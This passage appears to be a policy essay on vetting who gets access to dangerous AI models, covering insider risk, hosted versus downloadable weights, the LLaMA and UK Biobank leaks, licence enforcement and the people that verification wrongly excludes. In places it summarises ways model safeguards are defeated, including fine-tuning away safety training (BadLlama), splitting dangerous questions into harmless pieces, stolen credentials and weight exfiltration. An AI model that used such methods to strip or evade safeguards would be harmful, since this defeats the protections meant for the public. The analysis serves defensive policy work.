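If the FBI was wrong about Ivins, his case is weaker evidence about insiders, but reviewers would still have trouble identifying insiders with harmful purposes. Chan and colleagues note that insiders can bypass verification, authorisation and monitoring, which makes safeguards on the model itself less effective. Misuse by experts is especially hard to detect through monitoring. A vaccine researcher routinely asks about dangerous pathogens, so a question with a harmful purpose would stand out less than it would from someone outside the field.

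A provider can reduce the damage by limiting what even trusted people receive. Marshall and colleagues would withhold the most dangerous knowledge even from verified scientists, except for researchers who test whether developers have removed it from a model. Anthropic similarly bans some uses at every level of its security program. These rules don't require anyone to detect bad intent, but they deny some honest experts material their work needs, so they suit a few extreme subjects better than all of virology.

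### What imperfect checks can still do

Supporters of vetting can accept most of this and still want checks. An attacker who must show a passport, find a cooperative institution and explain a project faces more work and risk than one who only types a question, so some will give up. Wybitul argues that splitting a dangerous question into harmless pieces would become much harder, because the attacker would need real credentials as well as clever wording. Checks may therefore prevent harm even if reviewers never refuse an attacker, because the people they deter don't apply.

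A written purpose is useful even if the reviewer can't tell whether it is sincere. NIH could identify seven cases of unapproved research because each researcher had recorded their plans. A model provider that hosts its model can hold customers to their stated purposes in the same way.

How much this deters people depends on the attacker and on what happens after a refusal. Losing access for three months is a serious penalty for a scientist with a paper to finish, but means little to someone planning an attack. Kane and Parker found that very few DNA firms had defined procedures for reporting suspicious orders to the police, and some didn't know how to. If a firm turns a customer away without telling anyone, the customer can try another firm. Checks probably work best against impulsive or poorly organised people, and worst against foreign intelligence services and established insiders. That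 may be enough to justify them for a hosted model, because they leave fewer people for monitoring to catch. They are much weaker as the only protection for a model that people can download.

### How to find out whether reviewers get it right

Providers could settle much of this by publishing their error rates, but they would have to measure them first. A company knows how many people it refused but not how many of them were honest. To estimate that, it could pay independent investigators to look thoroughly into a random sample of refused applicants. If 490 of 500 turned out to be ordinary researchers, the company would know that its check was catching very few attackers relative to the number of legitimate researchers it refused.

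False approvals are harder to measure, because impostors who are approved don't reveal themselves. The company could have testers submit fake applications and count how many were approved. IBBIS already uses a dozen invented customers to train DNA firms' staff, and the Engineering Biology Research Consortium is developing customer profiles for testing firms' screening. If a provider received 100 fake applications and stopped 90, its true rate of catching applicants like these would probably be between 82% and 95%. Real attackers might be more or less skilled than the testers.

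Blind re-review would show whether decisions depend on who makes them. A provider could give the same 500 applications to two teams that didn't know each other's decisions, as NeurIPS did with conference papers. If the teams often disagreed, at least one of them must often be wrong. Agreement would be less informative, since the same forged letter could fool both teams.

Audits would show how approved users behave once they have access, which vetting can't do. GAO recommended that NIH monitor researchers' compliance proactively, and NIH (2025) cited that recommendation in December when it proposed revising its genetic data policy. Audits are good at finding common problems, such as shared passwords and projects that have drifted from their approved purpose, but poor at finding rare attackers. In the example of 10,000 applicants, a provider that audited 500 approved users at random would have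 only about a 5% chance of including the one attacker. It would do better to select some of the 500 for unusual requests, but it can do this only if it still hosts the model.

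## Do restrictions still hold once a user has the model?

Suppose a reviewer approves a biologist to use a model for vaccine research, on the condition that the biologist doesn't share it with outsiders or use it to work on other viruses. Whether anyone can enforce those terms a year later depends mainly on where the model's weights are. If the provider kept them, it can check the biologist's requests and close the account. If they are on the biologist's own computer, the provider may have little to rely on beyond the biologist's signed agreement to follow the terms.

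Developers use five main arrangements, listed here from the most lasting control to the least:

| Arrangement | Can the provider see how people use the model? | Can it withdraw access? | Can it prevent copying? | Do the safeguards stay in place? | What can a review still enforce? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Yes, if it monitors requests | Yes, within minutes | It keeps the weights, but users can share logins and answers | Yes, and it can improve them | Limits on users, purposes and projects |
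| Weights in a protected environment | Mostly, though it may not understand the user's code | Yes | Largely, if it checks what leaves | Users can remove them, but only inside | Limits on projects, and on what users take away |
| Weights sent to approved applicants | No | Only on paper | No | Only if the user keeps them | The first decision, and a contract with a known person |
| Download behind a form or click-through | No | Only for future downloads | No | Only if the user keeps them | Very little beyond the licence |
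| Fully open weights | No | No | No | Only if the user keeps them | Nothing after release |

A provider loses the most control when the weights leave its computers. After that, a form or contract may help identify someone who misbehaves, but it can't stop them.

### Unapproved users of Mythos

Even hosted access doesn't guarantee that only approved people use a model. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that a limited group of organisations would get Mythos Preview for defensive work. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to the model on the day of the announcement and had used it regularly since.

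Bloomberg relied on one unnamed person and documents it had viewed. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account. The unnamed person said the group hadn't used Mythos for cybersecurity.

Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access to its Mythos model "through one of our third-party vendor environments" (*Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports*, Arab News, 2026). *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026) cites reports that the users got in through a system linked to a contractor. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published the outcome of its investigation.

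If Bloomberg's account is right, the group got in through a supplier's systems, so Anthropic may have judged its partners well and still lost control of who used the model. Nobody seems to have stopped the group for two weeks. A provider can see every request and still not realise that an unauthorised person is sending them, especially if the requests are ordinary. But as far as anyone has reported, the group never had the weights, so Anthropic could still shut it out.

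Reports of Chinese access are much weaker. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cited one person who said the June export controls were partly a response to suspicions that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. It was unclear which group it was or how it might have gained access. Anthropic said the White House hadn't raised Chinese access when the two discussed the controls.

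The Decoder's *Alleged China ties at SK Telecom alarmed US officials* summarises a Wired report about SK Telecom, a South Korean phone company that had access to Mythos through Project Glasswing. US officials were worried about the company's alleged links to China, which it denied. The White House told Anthropic to cut SK Telecom off, and Anthropic did so at once. SK Telecom was an approved user, so this wasn't a break-in. The case is better evidence that a company hosting a model can withdraw access quickly than that anyone in China used the model.

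Claims by resellers deserve even more caution. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off* describes sellers who use stolen credentials to offer ordinary Claude access and sometimes supply a different model from the one they advertise. An advertisement for Mythos would therefore be poor evidence that the seller had it.

Account theft is well established. Zorz (2026) reports in *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions* that Anthropic began locking people out of Claude accounts in August after malware stole their login sessions. A thief who takes over a vetted researcher's session gets the researcher's permissions without being reviewed. The provider is most likely to notice the theft through a change in behaviour, which is harder to spot if the provider keeps no records.

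### Working on weights the provider still holds

Some researchers need to look inside a model or retrain it, which an ordinary API doesn't allow. In a protected environment, they log in to a computer that the provider controls and run their own code on the weights. Before they can take results out, staff or software check the files. The provider can log which programs ran and delete the workspace when the project ends.

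Checking the size of those files goes a long way towards protecting the weights. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. If each researcher can export 100 megabytes a week, smuggling out the whole model would take:

140,000 megabytes ÷ 100 megabytes a week = 1,400 weeks, or about 27 years

Even with the weights compressed to a quarter of their size, weekly exports would still take almost seven years. A researcher with several accomplices could go faster, but the pattern would be easier to notice.

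The same limit does little to contain dangerous results. A coronavirus genome is about 30,000 letters long, so a design for one fits in a 30-kilobyte text file, and a week's allowance would hold more than 3,000 such files. To contain dangerous results, somebody has to understand what the files contain, which is slow and takes the same rare expertise as reviewing the project did. The researcher may also have removed the model's refusals, perhaps with permission, in which case the protection comes from keeping the altered model inside.

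A provider can also install encrypted weights on a customer's own machines, using chips that unlock them only inside a sealed part of the processor. This would suit a bank or an army that wants to keep its questions on site. But the customer then has physical access to the hardware, and TEE.fail, a 2025 paper, showed that someone with such access could defeat leading versions of this protection with less than $1,000 of equipment. The protection is reasonable against a careless employee, but it is doubtful that it would stop a foreign intelligence service.

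### From OPT-175B to LLaMA

Meta twice tried sending model weights to people it had approved. In May 2022 it introduced OPT-175B, a language model the same size as GPT-3. Anyone could download the smaller versions, but people had to apply for OPT-175B. Meta offered it to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry laboratories, under a licence that prohibited commercial use.

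OPT-175B had no leak as famous as the later LLaMA leak, which may have been due more to the model's size than to Meta's vetting. At two bytes per parameter, OPT-175B filled 350 gigabytes and needed several expensive graphics processors, so few people could have used a stolen copy. People also had less reason to want one, because a research project called Alpa ran the model on a free public website, where visitors could use it without Meta having approved them.

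Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 and again considered applications for access case by case. The model came in four sizes, from 7 to 65 billion parameters, and Meta reported that the 13-billion version beat GPT-3 on most tests. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on the public forum 4chan. By mid-March, a programmer had the smallest version running on a laptop.

Meta asked websites to take copies down and said it would continue sharing the model with approved researchers. By then, anyone who wanted LLaMA could get it without applying. The public never learned who leaked the weights, so it isn't clear whether Meta had approved a dishonest person or someone had copied the files from an honest one.

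The leak is strong evidence that this form of approval failed to contain the model, but weaker evidence of harm, because models in 2023 couldn't give much help with a serious attack and many of the people who used the leaked weights were hobbyists and researchers. The same failure would matter more with a model that could carry out a long intrusion by itself.

Meta later said it had received more than 100,000 requests for LLaMA. Even very reliable recipients become a problem at that scale. The following table uses invented probabilities that any one approved recipient leaks the weights, on purpose or by accident, and assumes that recipients act independently:

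| Approved recipients | Chance of at least one leak if each has a 0.1% chance | If each has a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10% |
| 50 | 5% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 63% | Almost 100% |

Sending a model's weights to ten laboratories with good security may be reasonable, but sending them to 1,000 is close to publishing them, because a copy is likely to leak over time. This puts people who followed the rules at a disadvantage, since they had to apply for access while others used the leaked copy.

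Meta mostly stopped selecting users when it released its next model, Llama 2, in July 2023. People who wanted the model filled in a form with their details and accepted a licence that allowed most commercial use. Other accounts on Hugging Face soon offered copies without the form. A developer can still use such a form to collect names and refuse people in countries under sanctions, but it does little to stop anyone willing to type a false name or download a copy from somewhere else.

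The safeguards in Llama 2 were no more durable. In *BadLlama*, Gade, Lermen and colleagues (2023) removed the safety training from the 13-billion-parameter chat version for less than $200 while keeping its general abilities. Anyone with the altered version could then share it, so later users wouldn't need to spend the $200.

### Approved data from UK Biobank

UK Biobank has more experience than any AI company in sharing sensitive files with approved outsiders. Its records cover 500,000 volunteers but leave out their names. Thousands of scientists around the world have passed its review, and for years they downloaded the data to their own institutions' computers.

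Some of those data became public on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, probably through carelessness in most cases. Journals and funders encourage scientists to publish the code behind their results, and a scientist who uploads a whole project folder can easily include the data too. UK Biobank asked GitHub to remove the files, but it couldn't know who had already copied them.

A more serious case followed in April 2026, when the British government told Parliament that sellers had advertised UK Biobank data on the Chinese shopping site Alibaba. At least one of the three listings appeared to include data on all 500,000 volunteers. The government said it believed nobody had bought the data before the listings came down. UK Biobank traced the listings to three research institutions that had obtained access properly, and suspended all three.

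UK Biobank had already moved most users to an online research platform, where they could analyse the data without having their own copy. But the platform let them export files. After the listings appeared, UK Biobank paused access and began restricting how much researchers could export. A platform that allows large exports may protect data little better than downloads do.

UK Biobank was able to find and punish the institutions behind the leak because it knew whom it had approved. An AI developer that sent weights to named laboratories could do the same if it could tell their copies apart, but it couldn't undo the leak. Leaked weights can also help someone attack people who have no connection with the project, whereas a leaked health record harms the person it describes.

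### Licences that are meant to follow the model

A developer can't monitor how people use a model they have downloaded, but it can try to bind them by contract or copyright. The best-known family of use-restriction licences is RAIL, short for Responsible AI Licences. The image generator Stable Diffusion came with one in 2022. That licence lets people copy, change and sell the model but forbids certain uses, including harassment, spreading false information to harm others, and giving medical advice.

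The licence requires anyone who passes on the weights, or a modified version of them, to impose the same restrictions on the next user, who must do the same. It also reserves the developer's right to restrict a misused model remotely, and calls for users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. Neither of these last two provisions helps much when the weights are a file on a computer that may be offline.

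Meta released Llama under its own licence, which includes an acceptable use policy that bans weapons development and military work, among other things. Anyone who redistributes the model must include the licence agreement. Meta can end the licence of anyone who breaks the agreement, and they must then delete their copy. Companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 2 came out needed separate permission. That clause is probably one of the easier ones to enforce, because very few companies are that large and all of them have legal teams.

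Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, doubt that these licences have much legal force. A licence permits something the law would otherwise forbid, which for software is usually copying a copyrighted work. But a training algorithm produces a model's weights, and courts could treat them as purely functional, like the steps of a procedure. Copyright doesn't protect purely functional material.

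Whether a model's weights are under copyright matters most for people who never dealt with the developer. Suppose Ana downloads an image model, accepts its licence, modifies the model and uploads it without the restrictions. Ben downloads Ana's version and uses it to harass a colleague. If the original weights are under copyright, Ben needed the developer's permission to copy them, whether or not Ben saw the licence. If they aren't, the developer can rely only on Ana's agreement to the licence, which Ben never made.

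Even the claim against Ana might fail, because courts in some parts of the United States won't enforce a contract that forbids copying something that copyright law lets anyone copy. Henderson and Lemley find that other federal laws, such as the one against breaking into computers, offer little help. Restrictions also don't carry over to a model's output. If Ana posts a million of the model's answers online, a competitor can train a new model on them without having agreed to anything.

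By 2024, according to Henderson and Lemley, AI developers had suspended some accounts but had never sought damages or a court order to enforce such terms. Stable Diffusion offered an obvious test, since many people were using versions of it to make sexual images of others without their consent. Cost doesn't explain the lack of lawsuits very well, because some of these developers are among the richest companies in the world. San Francisco's city attorney, rather than a developer, sued websites that misused open image models.

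Henderson and Lemley don't think every such term should be enforceable, because a developer could use one to stop a rival or to threaten a researcher who exposes a flaw. They would prefer laws that ban harmful uses directly, whoever owns the model. The strongest reply is that legislators are slow, and that even a licence that may not be enforceable gives a careful company's lawyers a reason to reject prohibited uses. But on this argument, the licence works mainly on people who were already inclined to obey it.

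Under California's AI Transparency Act, a developer that licenses a system for generating content must require in the licence that the customer preserve the system's ability to mark its output as AI-generated. If the developer learns that a customer has disabled this, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours. Revoking the licence can mean switching off the model if the developer hosts it, but a customer who has downloaded the weights still has the model after losing permission to use it.

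In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group that had used stolen customer credentials to reach its hosted AI service and produce images that Microsoft's rules forbid. A court let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation. But the group had broken into a hosted service, and Microsoft still controlled the model. There is no well-known case of a developer winning damages over a forbidden use of downloaded weights.

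In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted an early Llama model for military purposes, despite Llama's ban on military use. Meta said the use was unauthorised and broke its policy. But Meta could not switch the model off, and suing the researchers in an American court would probably have achieved nothing.

### How often restrictions disappear

Around 40,000 models and software projects carried licences like these by the end of 2023, according to *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024). Developers who reuse a model often drop its restrictions. For *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 1.6 million models on Hugging Face and 140,000 projects on GitHub. In 35.5% of the cases where they could follow a model into an application, the application's developers removed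 restrictive terms by adopting a more permissive licence.

Those applications lost clauses but didn't necessarily break them, and most are probably harmless. The study also covers restrictions other than bans on particular uses. But the result suggests that someone like Ben will often receive a model with no sign of what its developer prohibited.

Model documentation doesn't fill the gap. *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2024) examined, among other material, the descriptions of 1,869 widely downloaded models on Hugging Face. A keyword search found 656 that seemed to discuss ethics, but a manual check of a sample of these found that 36% did not. These figures suggest that only about 22% of the descriptions discussed ethics.

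Gao and colleagues closely read 265 documents from Hugging Face and GitHub. Many projects had reused the same passages word for word. Most of the text described what might go wrong, usually briefly, and the few suggestions for preventing it were rarely concrete enough to follow. A hospital that reads only that a model may be biased still doesn't know what to test before using it.

Some people ignore restrictions they can easily read. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt found almost 35,000 downloadable model variants for making images of identifiable people, 96% of them women. Users had downloaded them nearly 15 million times since late 2022, mostly from the site Civitai. Many of the variants were meant for making intimate images, which the sites' rules prohibited.

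Civitai changed its policy in May 2025, banning models of real people under pressure from the companies that process its payments. Users then moved thousands of the models to Hugging Face. Some enforcement is still possible after open release, because a website can remove a file and a payment company can refuse to serve the website. This makes a model harder to find, which may be enough to deter a teenager with a cruel idea, but it doesn't stop someone who already has a copy.

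### Reviewing a release instead of its users

Ethics review of individual users isn't feasible for a model with open weights, because nobody has to apply or describe a project to get it. Reviewers can instead assess the release itself by asking what would happen if everyone had the model, including people who will retrain it.

OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025 after testing what an attacker with money and skill could do with them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how its researchers fine-tuned the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The fine-tuned model still did worse than o3, which OpenAI offered only as a hosted service, but it might add slightly to what people could already do in biology with other open models.

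This is a much better test than checking whether the finished chatbot refuses dangerous questions, because an attacker would remove the refusals first. An outside board could check whether the testers tried hard enough and picked the right comparison. It could then recommend publishing the model, waiting, releasing a smaller version or, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro, removing some dangerous knowledge first.

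The board would have to decide with less information than a reviewer of hosted access has, and it would get only one chance. Testers can try the attacks they know about today, but two years later someone may have better fine-tuning methods, or may connect the old model to new software that makes it more useful. A host that discovered this could add a safeguard, but a developer of open weights could only publish a warning. Reviewers should therefore want a clear margin of safety, especially in biology. They can't determine the size of that margin by testing alone, because it depends on a judgement about risk.

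### Splitting or delaying a release

As a compromise between publishing a model and keeping it private, developers can host it for everybody and give the weights to a few, roughly as Google DeepMind does with AlphaFold 3. Most people just want the model's answers, so they lose little by using a website. The main exceptions are institutions with data they can't send to a provider and scientists who study the model's inner workings.

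If some users work in a protected environment and others receive the weights, security depends on the second group. If each of ten recipients has a 0.1% chance of leaking the weights, the total risk is about 1%, which may already be too much if a leak would be disastrous. Each new recipient adds to that risk, so the developer has to resist adding more every month. It makes sense to try the protected environment first and send the weights only to users who can show that it won't work for them.

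Another compromise is to host a model first and publish the weights later. The delay gives defenders a head start and lets the developer learn from real requests what people try to do with the model. The developer wouldn't see those requests if it published the weights on the first day. If it found several serious attempts at misuse in the first three months, it could postpone the release.

In its 2024 report on open models, as quoted by Henderson and Lemley, the US telecommunications agency NTIA said the government could require developers to widen access in stages while they studied the effects, and an agency could approve a model's licence before the weights were released. Staged access seems more useful than licence approval, because an official who insists on a well-drafted licence still can't make users read it.

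A delay in publishing a model's weights should end when the danger has fallen, for example because defenders have installed most of the repairs. A fixed date is simpler, but the danger may be just as great by then. Delays also do little about a threat that has no repair, and they fail if the weights leak early, as Stable Diffusion's did. Still, starting with hosted access keeps the developer's options open, because it can publish the weights later but can't withdraw them afterward.

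### Measuring how well approved downloads stay contained

OPT-175B and LLaMA are too few and too different to show how often approved downloads leak. A useful record would cover every model distributed this way, including those that never made the news. The developer of each model would publish how many people received the weights, what security measures they had to take, when any copy first appeared elsewhere, and whether an approved recipient was responsible.

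Even a good record would take time to become convincing. If 20 such releases went a year without a leak, the true leak rate could still be as high as about 14% per release. The count would also include only leaks that somebody noticed, and a copy that a researcher quietly gives to a friend is harder to find than one posted on a public forum.

Developers could make leaks easier to trace by slightly changing each recipient's weights so that every copy has a unique mark. They would need to check that the mark survives fine-tuning and compression. A developer could also run an experiment by sending marked copies of a harmless model to 500 approved laboratories under the usual conditions. Over the next two years, it could search public sites for those copies and audit a random sample of the laboratories to see who else could open the files. The audits would probably be more informative than the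 search because they could find weak security before anyone had exploited it.

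## Who is wrongly shut out, and who answers for refusals?

Any provider that checks its users will turn away some honest people, and it will turn away some groups more often than others. A professor at a large American university can quickly provide an institutional email address, a list of publications and a biosafety officer's name. An equally honest researcher working alone in Lagos may have none of these. Carter and Butchello warn that measures of legitimacy often favour people at established, well-funded institutions over those at newer or poorer ones, particularly in the Global South.

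That warning is based on the judgement of people who know the field, not on a count of refusals. No large AI access program appears to publish its refusal rates by country or type of applicant. The programs' rules show who can't qualify, but not how many such people there are or how many of them would have used the model well.

| Group | What stands in their way | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Independent researchers | OpenAI's biology programs accept only organisations and university labs | The rules exclude them, but nobody has counted them |
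| Small firms | OpenAI expects formal controls on staff and "enterprise-grade security" | Some will probably fail or not apply |
| New institutions | Anthropic wants small testing firms without a strong credential to have been registered for a year | The rule delays some of them, but nobody has counted them |
| Scientists in poorer countries | Regional limits, cost, and reviewers who don't know their institutions | Some limits are in the rules, while the bias is a prediction |
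| Foreign nationals | A government can bar them by nationality | The June directive did this to all of them |

### How the criteria work against each group

Independent biologists have few options at OpenAI. They can't qualify for its general biology program, because applicants must have a research purpose that fits their institution's mission. Cybersecurity is more open. Anthropic lets independent researchers, volunteer software maintainers and people who hunt bugs for rewards apply to its Cyber Verification Program as individuals. But eligibility can depend on how a customer gets access to the model. In *Anthropic Cybersecurity Verification Program*, a thread on the forum of the code editor Cursor, a reply said the program was available through Cursor to Enterprise teams but not to people on individual plans.

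Some programs exclude people only from a discount. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* provides free subscriptions to faculty and postdoctoral researchers who have published in the past three years, and Anthropic offers up to $20,000 in credits to scientists attached to research institutions. A retired virologist who qualifies for neither can still pay for the same service, so the exclusion may be a real hardship, but it isn't a refusal on security grounds.

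Small firms can have trouble meeting conditions that suit large ones. In its *Request access* form for GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI asks for staff controls much like those in its general biology program. A start-up with three employees can make one of them responsible for safety, but a confidential reporting channel offers little confidentiality when only two colleagues could have made the report. Excluding small firms is sometimes justified, because a firm with weak security is easier to steal from, even if its staff are honest.

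Scientists outside the United States can be excluded because of their location before anyone reads their application. OpenAI limits its academic plan for GPT-Rosalind to labs at US universities. Project Glasswing's original partners, listed in the Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing*, were all American. Prakash (2026), in *The fear around Mythos is also self-serving AI hype*, noted that India was seeking fair access to Mythos to protect its critical infrastructure, but thought the country would be safer relying more on open-source resources. Anthropic later extended Glasswing to more than 15 countries, in June.

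Exclusion by nationality is the best documented kind, since the June directive to Anthropic covered every foreign national. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that companies using a model under such an order might have to keep it from foreign employees and contractors, and check which internal tools send it prompts automatically. A hospital with a Canadian radiologist, for example, might not know which of its tools send these prompts. In genetics, NIH now refuses all new requests from certain countries.

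*Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) describes an automated identity check at a financial institution that roughly one in nine applicants couldn't complete, typically because they had lost access to an email address they had once registered or couldn't remember it. The system excluded these applicants before it had assessed anything else about them, so they wouldn't have been counted in a refusal rate. People who apply for a cybersecurity model are probably better at keeping track of their accounts, but an AI provider could still lose honest applicants this way without noticing.

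*Need or Reputation?* (2026) tested how language models allocate scarce academic resources, such as unpublished datasets, in a simulation. GPT, Gemini and Claude strongly favoured people from low-income countries. The smaller open models Gemma and Llama favoured people from the Global North, whatever their country's income. Most of the models favoured doctoral candidates and rarely chose undergraduates. None of the models was screening for dangerous applicants, so the results may not carry over to access reviews. But if a provider uses a model to assess applications, its choice of model could affect which countries' applicants get access.

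### What happens when Daybreak turns someone down

OpenAI's Daybreak gives approved security workers fewer refusals. OpenAI warns individuals that it may turn them down even if they meet its account-security requirements and pass an identity check run by Persona.

Under the current rules, an applicant who fails can try again only if the website offers another attempt. OpenAI tells applicants that its support staff can't override the decision, grant access or give details of the checks behind it. Persona tells people who have trouble that the business requesting verification sets the requirements and can help them. Together, these instructions can leave a refused applicant with nobody who will explain the decision.

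The rules used to be stricter, at least as support staff described them. In a thread on OpenAI's forum titled *Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a user wrote that they worked in security for a large company and already belonged to Anthropic's program. They had passed Persona's check, but OpenAI's page kept showing messages that they couldn't be verified or were ineligible. Support staff replied that the program "does not support retries or appeals". The user objected that the page had instructed them to retry, and that a colleague on the same team had got through after several tries on different devices. If this one person's account is accurate, the refusal was more likely caused by a technical fault than by a judgement about the user.

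In August 2026, existing users of Daybreak Blue began to report that it had disappeared from their accounts. Several wrote in *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account* that they had received no warning. A reply on OpenAI's behalf attributed this to a technical issue affecting "a limited set of users" and asked them to verify again. Some reported that the new verification failed. One said they were rejected three times and the page then wouldn't let them try again. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a user approved for more than a month wrote that support had confirmed the fault but couldn't restore the earlier approval, and called the new rejection a "definitive eligibility result".

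OpenAI has since apologised and called the removal its own error, but it still requires the people affected to reapply under the current eligibility rules, with no guarantee of regaining access. Some may have been ineligible under those rules for reasons they didn't know about. But users had to prove their case again because of the company's mistake, and those who failed couldn't find out why.

Other users described different problems:

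- In *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, a user lost access in July because their paid plan had ended. They bought a new plan but couldn't get past the verification page.
- In *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a user's work account wasn't eligible for the account-security setting that Daybreak requires. They wrote that support suggested a personal account, which the system then rejected.
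- In *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC*, a user in Saudi Arabia reported about ten failed attempts with an identity card and a passport. The country was on OpenAI's general list of supported countries, but Daybreak isn't available everywhere.

A separate rule might explain the trouble with the personal account. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* allows each person to verify only one account or organisation and warns that access may be blocked after further attempts. If Daybreak applies the same rule, support's advice could have caused the rejection.

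These posts show the kinds of mistake that an appeal would need to catch, but not how often Daybreak fails, because people who get through without trouble have little reason to write about it.

### Who holds the passport and who holds the prompts

An identity check also reduces the privacy of people who pass it. Once a provider has checked a user's passport, it can connect that user's questions to a named person rather than only to an email address.

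Anthropic also uses Persona. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, Persona collects and holds the user's ID and selfie, and Anthropic can view them through Persona's system when it needs to, for example to review an appeal. Anthropic can therefore see both a user's identity documents and their prompts, while Persona has only the documents. Anthropic promises not to train models on the identity data or share it for marketing, though it may have to hand the data over in response to a valid legal demand.

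Anthropic decides how long Persona keeps the documents, but its help page doesn't give a period. According to Persona's privacy policy, as quoted by a user in the forum thread *OpenAI - We need to talk about org verification*, Persona destroys face scans when the check is complete or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, depending on its customer's instructions. People can ask for deletion sooner, but Persona may have to keep some records for legal reasons. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* reports that Anthropic's policy has covered templates of facial geometry since July. Software can use these measurements to match one picture of a face with another.

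PiunikaWeb (2026) reported in February that security researchers claimed to have found 53 megabytes of code for Persona's government dashboard on an unprotected server. They said the code showed that the platform could send reports on suspicious activity to US financial investigators. Even if these claims are true, they don't mean that users' passports were exposed. But they help explain why a user who trusts the AI company might still hesitate.

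One of Carter and Butchello's interviewees suggested that scientists may have more to fear from their own government or employer than from a data thief. A virologist who studies how bat viruses infect human cells might worry that a hostile politician would demand the records. Such a scientist might never apply, and so would not be counted among the refusals.

A provider could reduce the risk by deleting documents as soon as the check is over and keeping only the result. But it would then have less to look at if the person appealed, and it might not notice someone using the same forged passport twice.

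Cryptography offers more protection. In the 1980s, the cryptographer David Chaum worked out how an organisation could sign a digital token without seeing its serial number. A university could check a biologist once and sign a token this way. The biologist would show the token to the AI provider, which could confirm that the university had signed it but couldn't learn whose it was, even with the university's help. The university wouldn't see the biologist's questions.

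This works less well when few people hold the same kind of token. If only four laboratories in a country qualify, a question about a rare parasite may identify one of them, as may a credit card or an internet address. Someone could also lend their token to a friend, although tying it to a physical key would make this harder. The main security objection is that investigators would have no name after an attack, and checks deter people partly because they fear being named. A third party could hold the means to reveal the name under a court order, but this wouldn't reassure a scientist who is afraid of the courts.

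### Paying customers, competitors and critics

A company may refuse someone for reasons unrelated to safety. Kembery and Reed worry that a developer will be too lenient with paying customers. It might also be too strict with people who don't pay. Daybreak, for example, requires a paid plan, though people don't become more dangerous when their subscriptions lapse. OpenAI could reply that payments can be traced and are harder to fake than email addresses. That is reasonable for new applicants, but less so for people whose passports OpenAI has already checked.

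In the summer of 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, saying that OpenAI had broken its terms, which forbid using Claude to build competing products. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety tests and benchmarking. This decision was openly commercial, but a company could make a similar one under a security program. If it gave no reasons, the rival would have trouble proving that the motive was commercial.

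Critics are more vulnerable than competitors because they usually have less money and fewer lawyers. Around the end of 2023, the film artist Reid Southen showed that the image generator Midjourney would produce close copies of scenes from well-known films. Midjourney banned Southen, who opened a new account to continue the tests and was banned again. The company could cite its rules, but the bans also stopped someone who was documenting a fault in its product.

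The leading developers support outside testing, but on their own terms. Anthropic pays people who find ways around its models' safeguards, but requires them to sign a non-disclosure agreement first. Secrecy makes sense until a flaw is fixed, since publishing it would help attackers, but it could also hide an embarrassing result for longer than necessary. OpenAI gives credits to safety researchers but holds them to its ordinary usage policies. It tells researchers who think they were suspended by mistake to appeal through its help centre. An appeal could help someone whom OpenAI had misunderstood, but not someone whose test required breaking a rule.

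*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* proposed two protections in 2024 for researchers who test AI models in good faith and follow accepted rules for reporting flaws. A developer would promise not to sue them, and it would not suspend their accounts for this work. Independent reviewers would help decide who qualified, so that the developer couldn't pick only friendly evaluators.

An attacker could try to pass as an evaluator, because both may ask a model for things it should refuse. The reviewers could require researchers to register tests in advance and use a separate account that the developer monitors closely. They could also exclude the most dangerous biology. With these limits, the proposal seems worth the risk for hosted models that the public can already use. The proposal does less for restricted models, because a promise not to close accounts doesn't help researchers who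 can't open one. A company's promise also wouldn't stop a government from prosecuting.

### Remedies and the security objections to them

Published criteria are the easiest remedy to defend. Impostors could use them to prepare the right documents, but that matters little if the evidence is hard to fake, such as public credit for finding a software flaw, which Anthropic accepts from testing firms. A provider can publish what applicants must show without revealing how it spots forgeries. The criteria should also allow substitute evidence. For example, a scientist from an unfamiliar university could offer a reference from a known collaborator.

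Giving reasons for a refusal is riskier, because an impostor who learns which check failed can fix that part and try again. But most useful reasons are harmless, and "your document was blurred", "we don't serve your country" or "we couldn't confirm your employer" would save an honest person days of guessing. US lenders already have to give refused applicants specific reasons, even though they screen for fraud too. US law also forbids a bank from telling customers that it has reported them as suspicious. An AI provider could similarly explain ordinary failures and say only "security grounds" for the few that depend on secret evidence.

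An independent appeal would help people whom the first reviewer misjudged, but it also gives attackers a second chance. In the earlier example of 10,000 applicants, the check refused about 500 honest people and nine attackers, and let one attacker in. Suppose everyone who was refused appeals, and the appeal clears 80% of the honest people but also 10% of the attackers:

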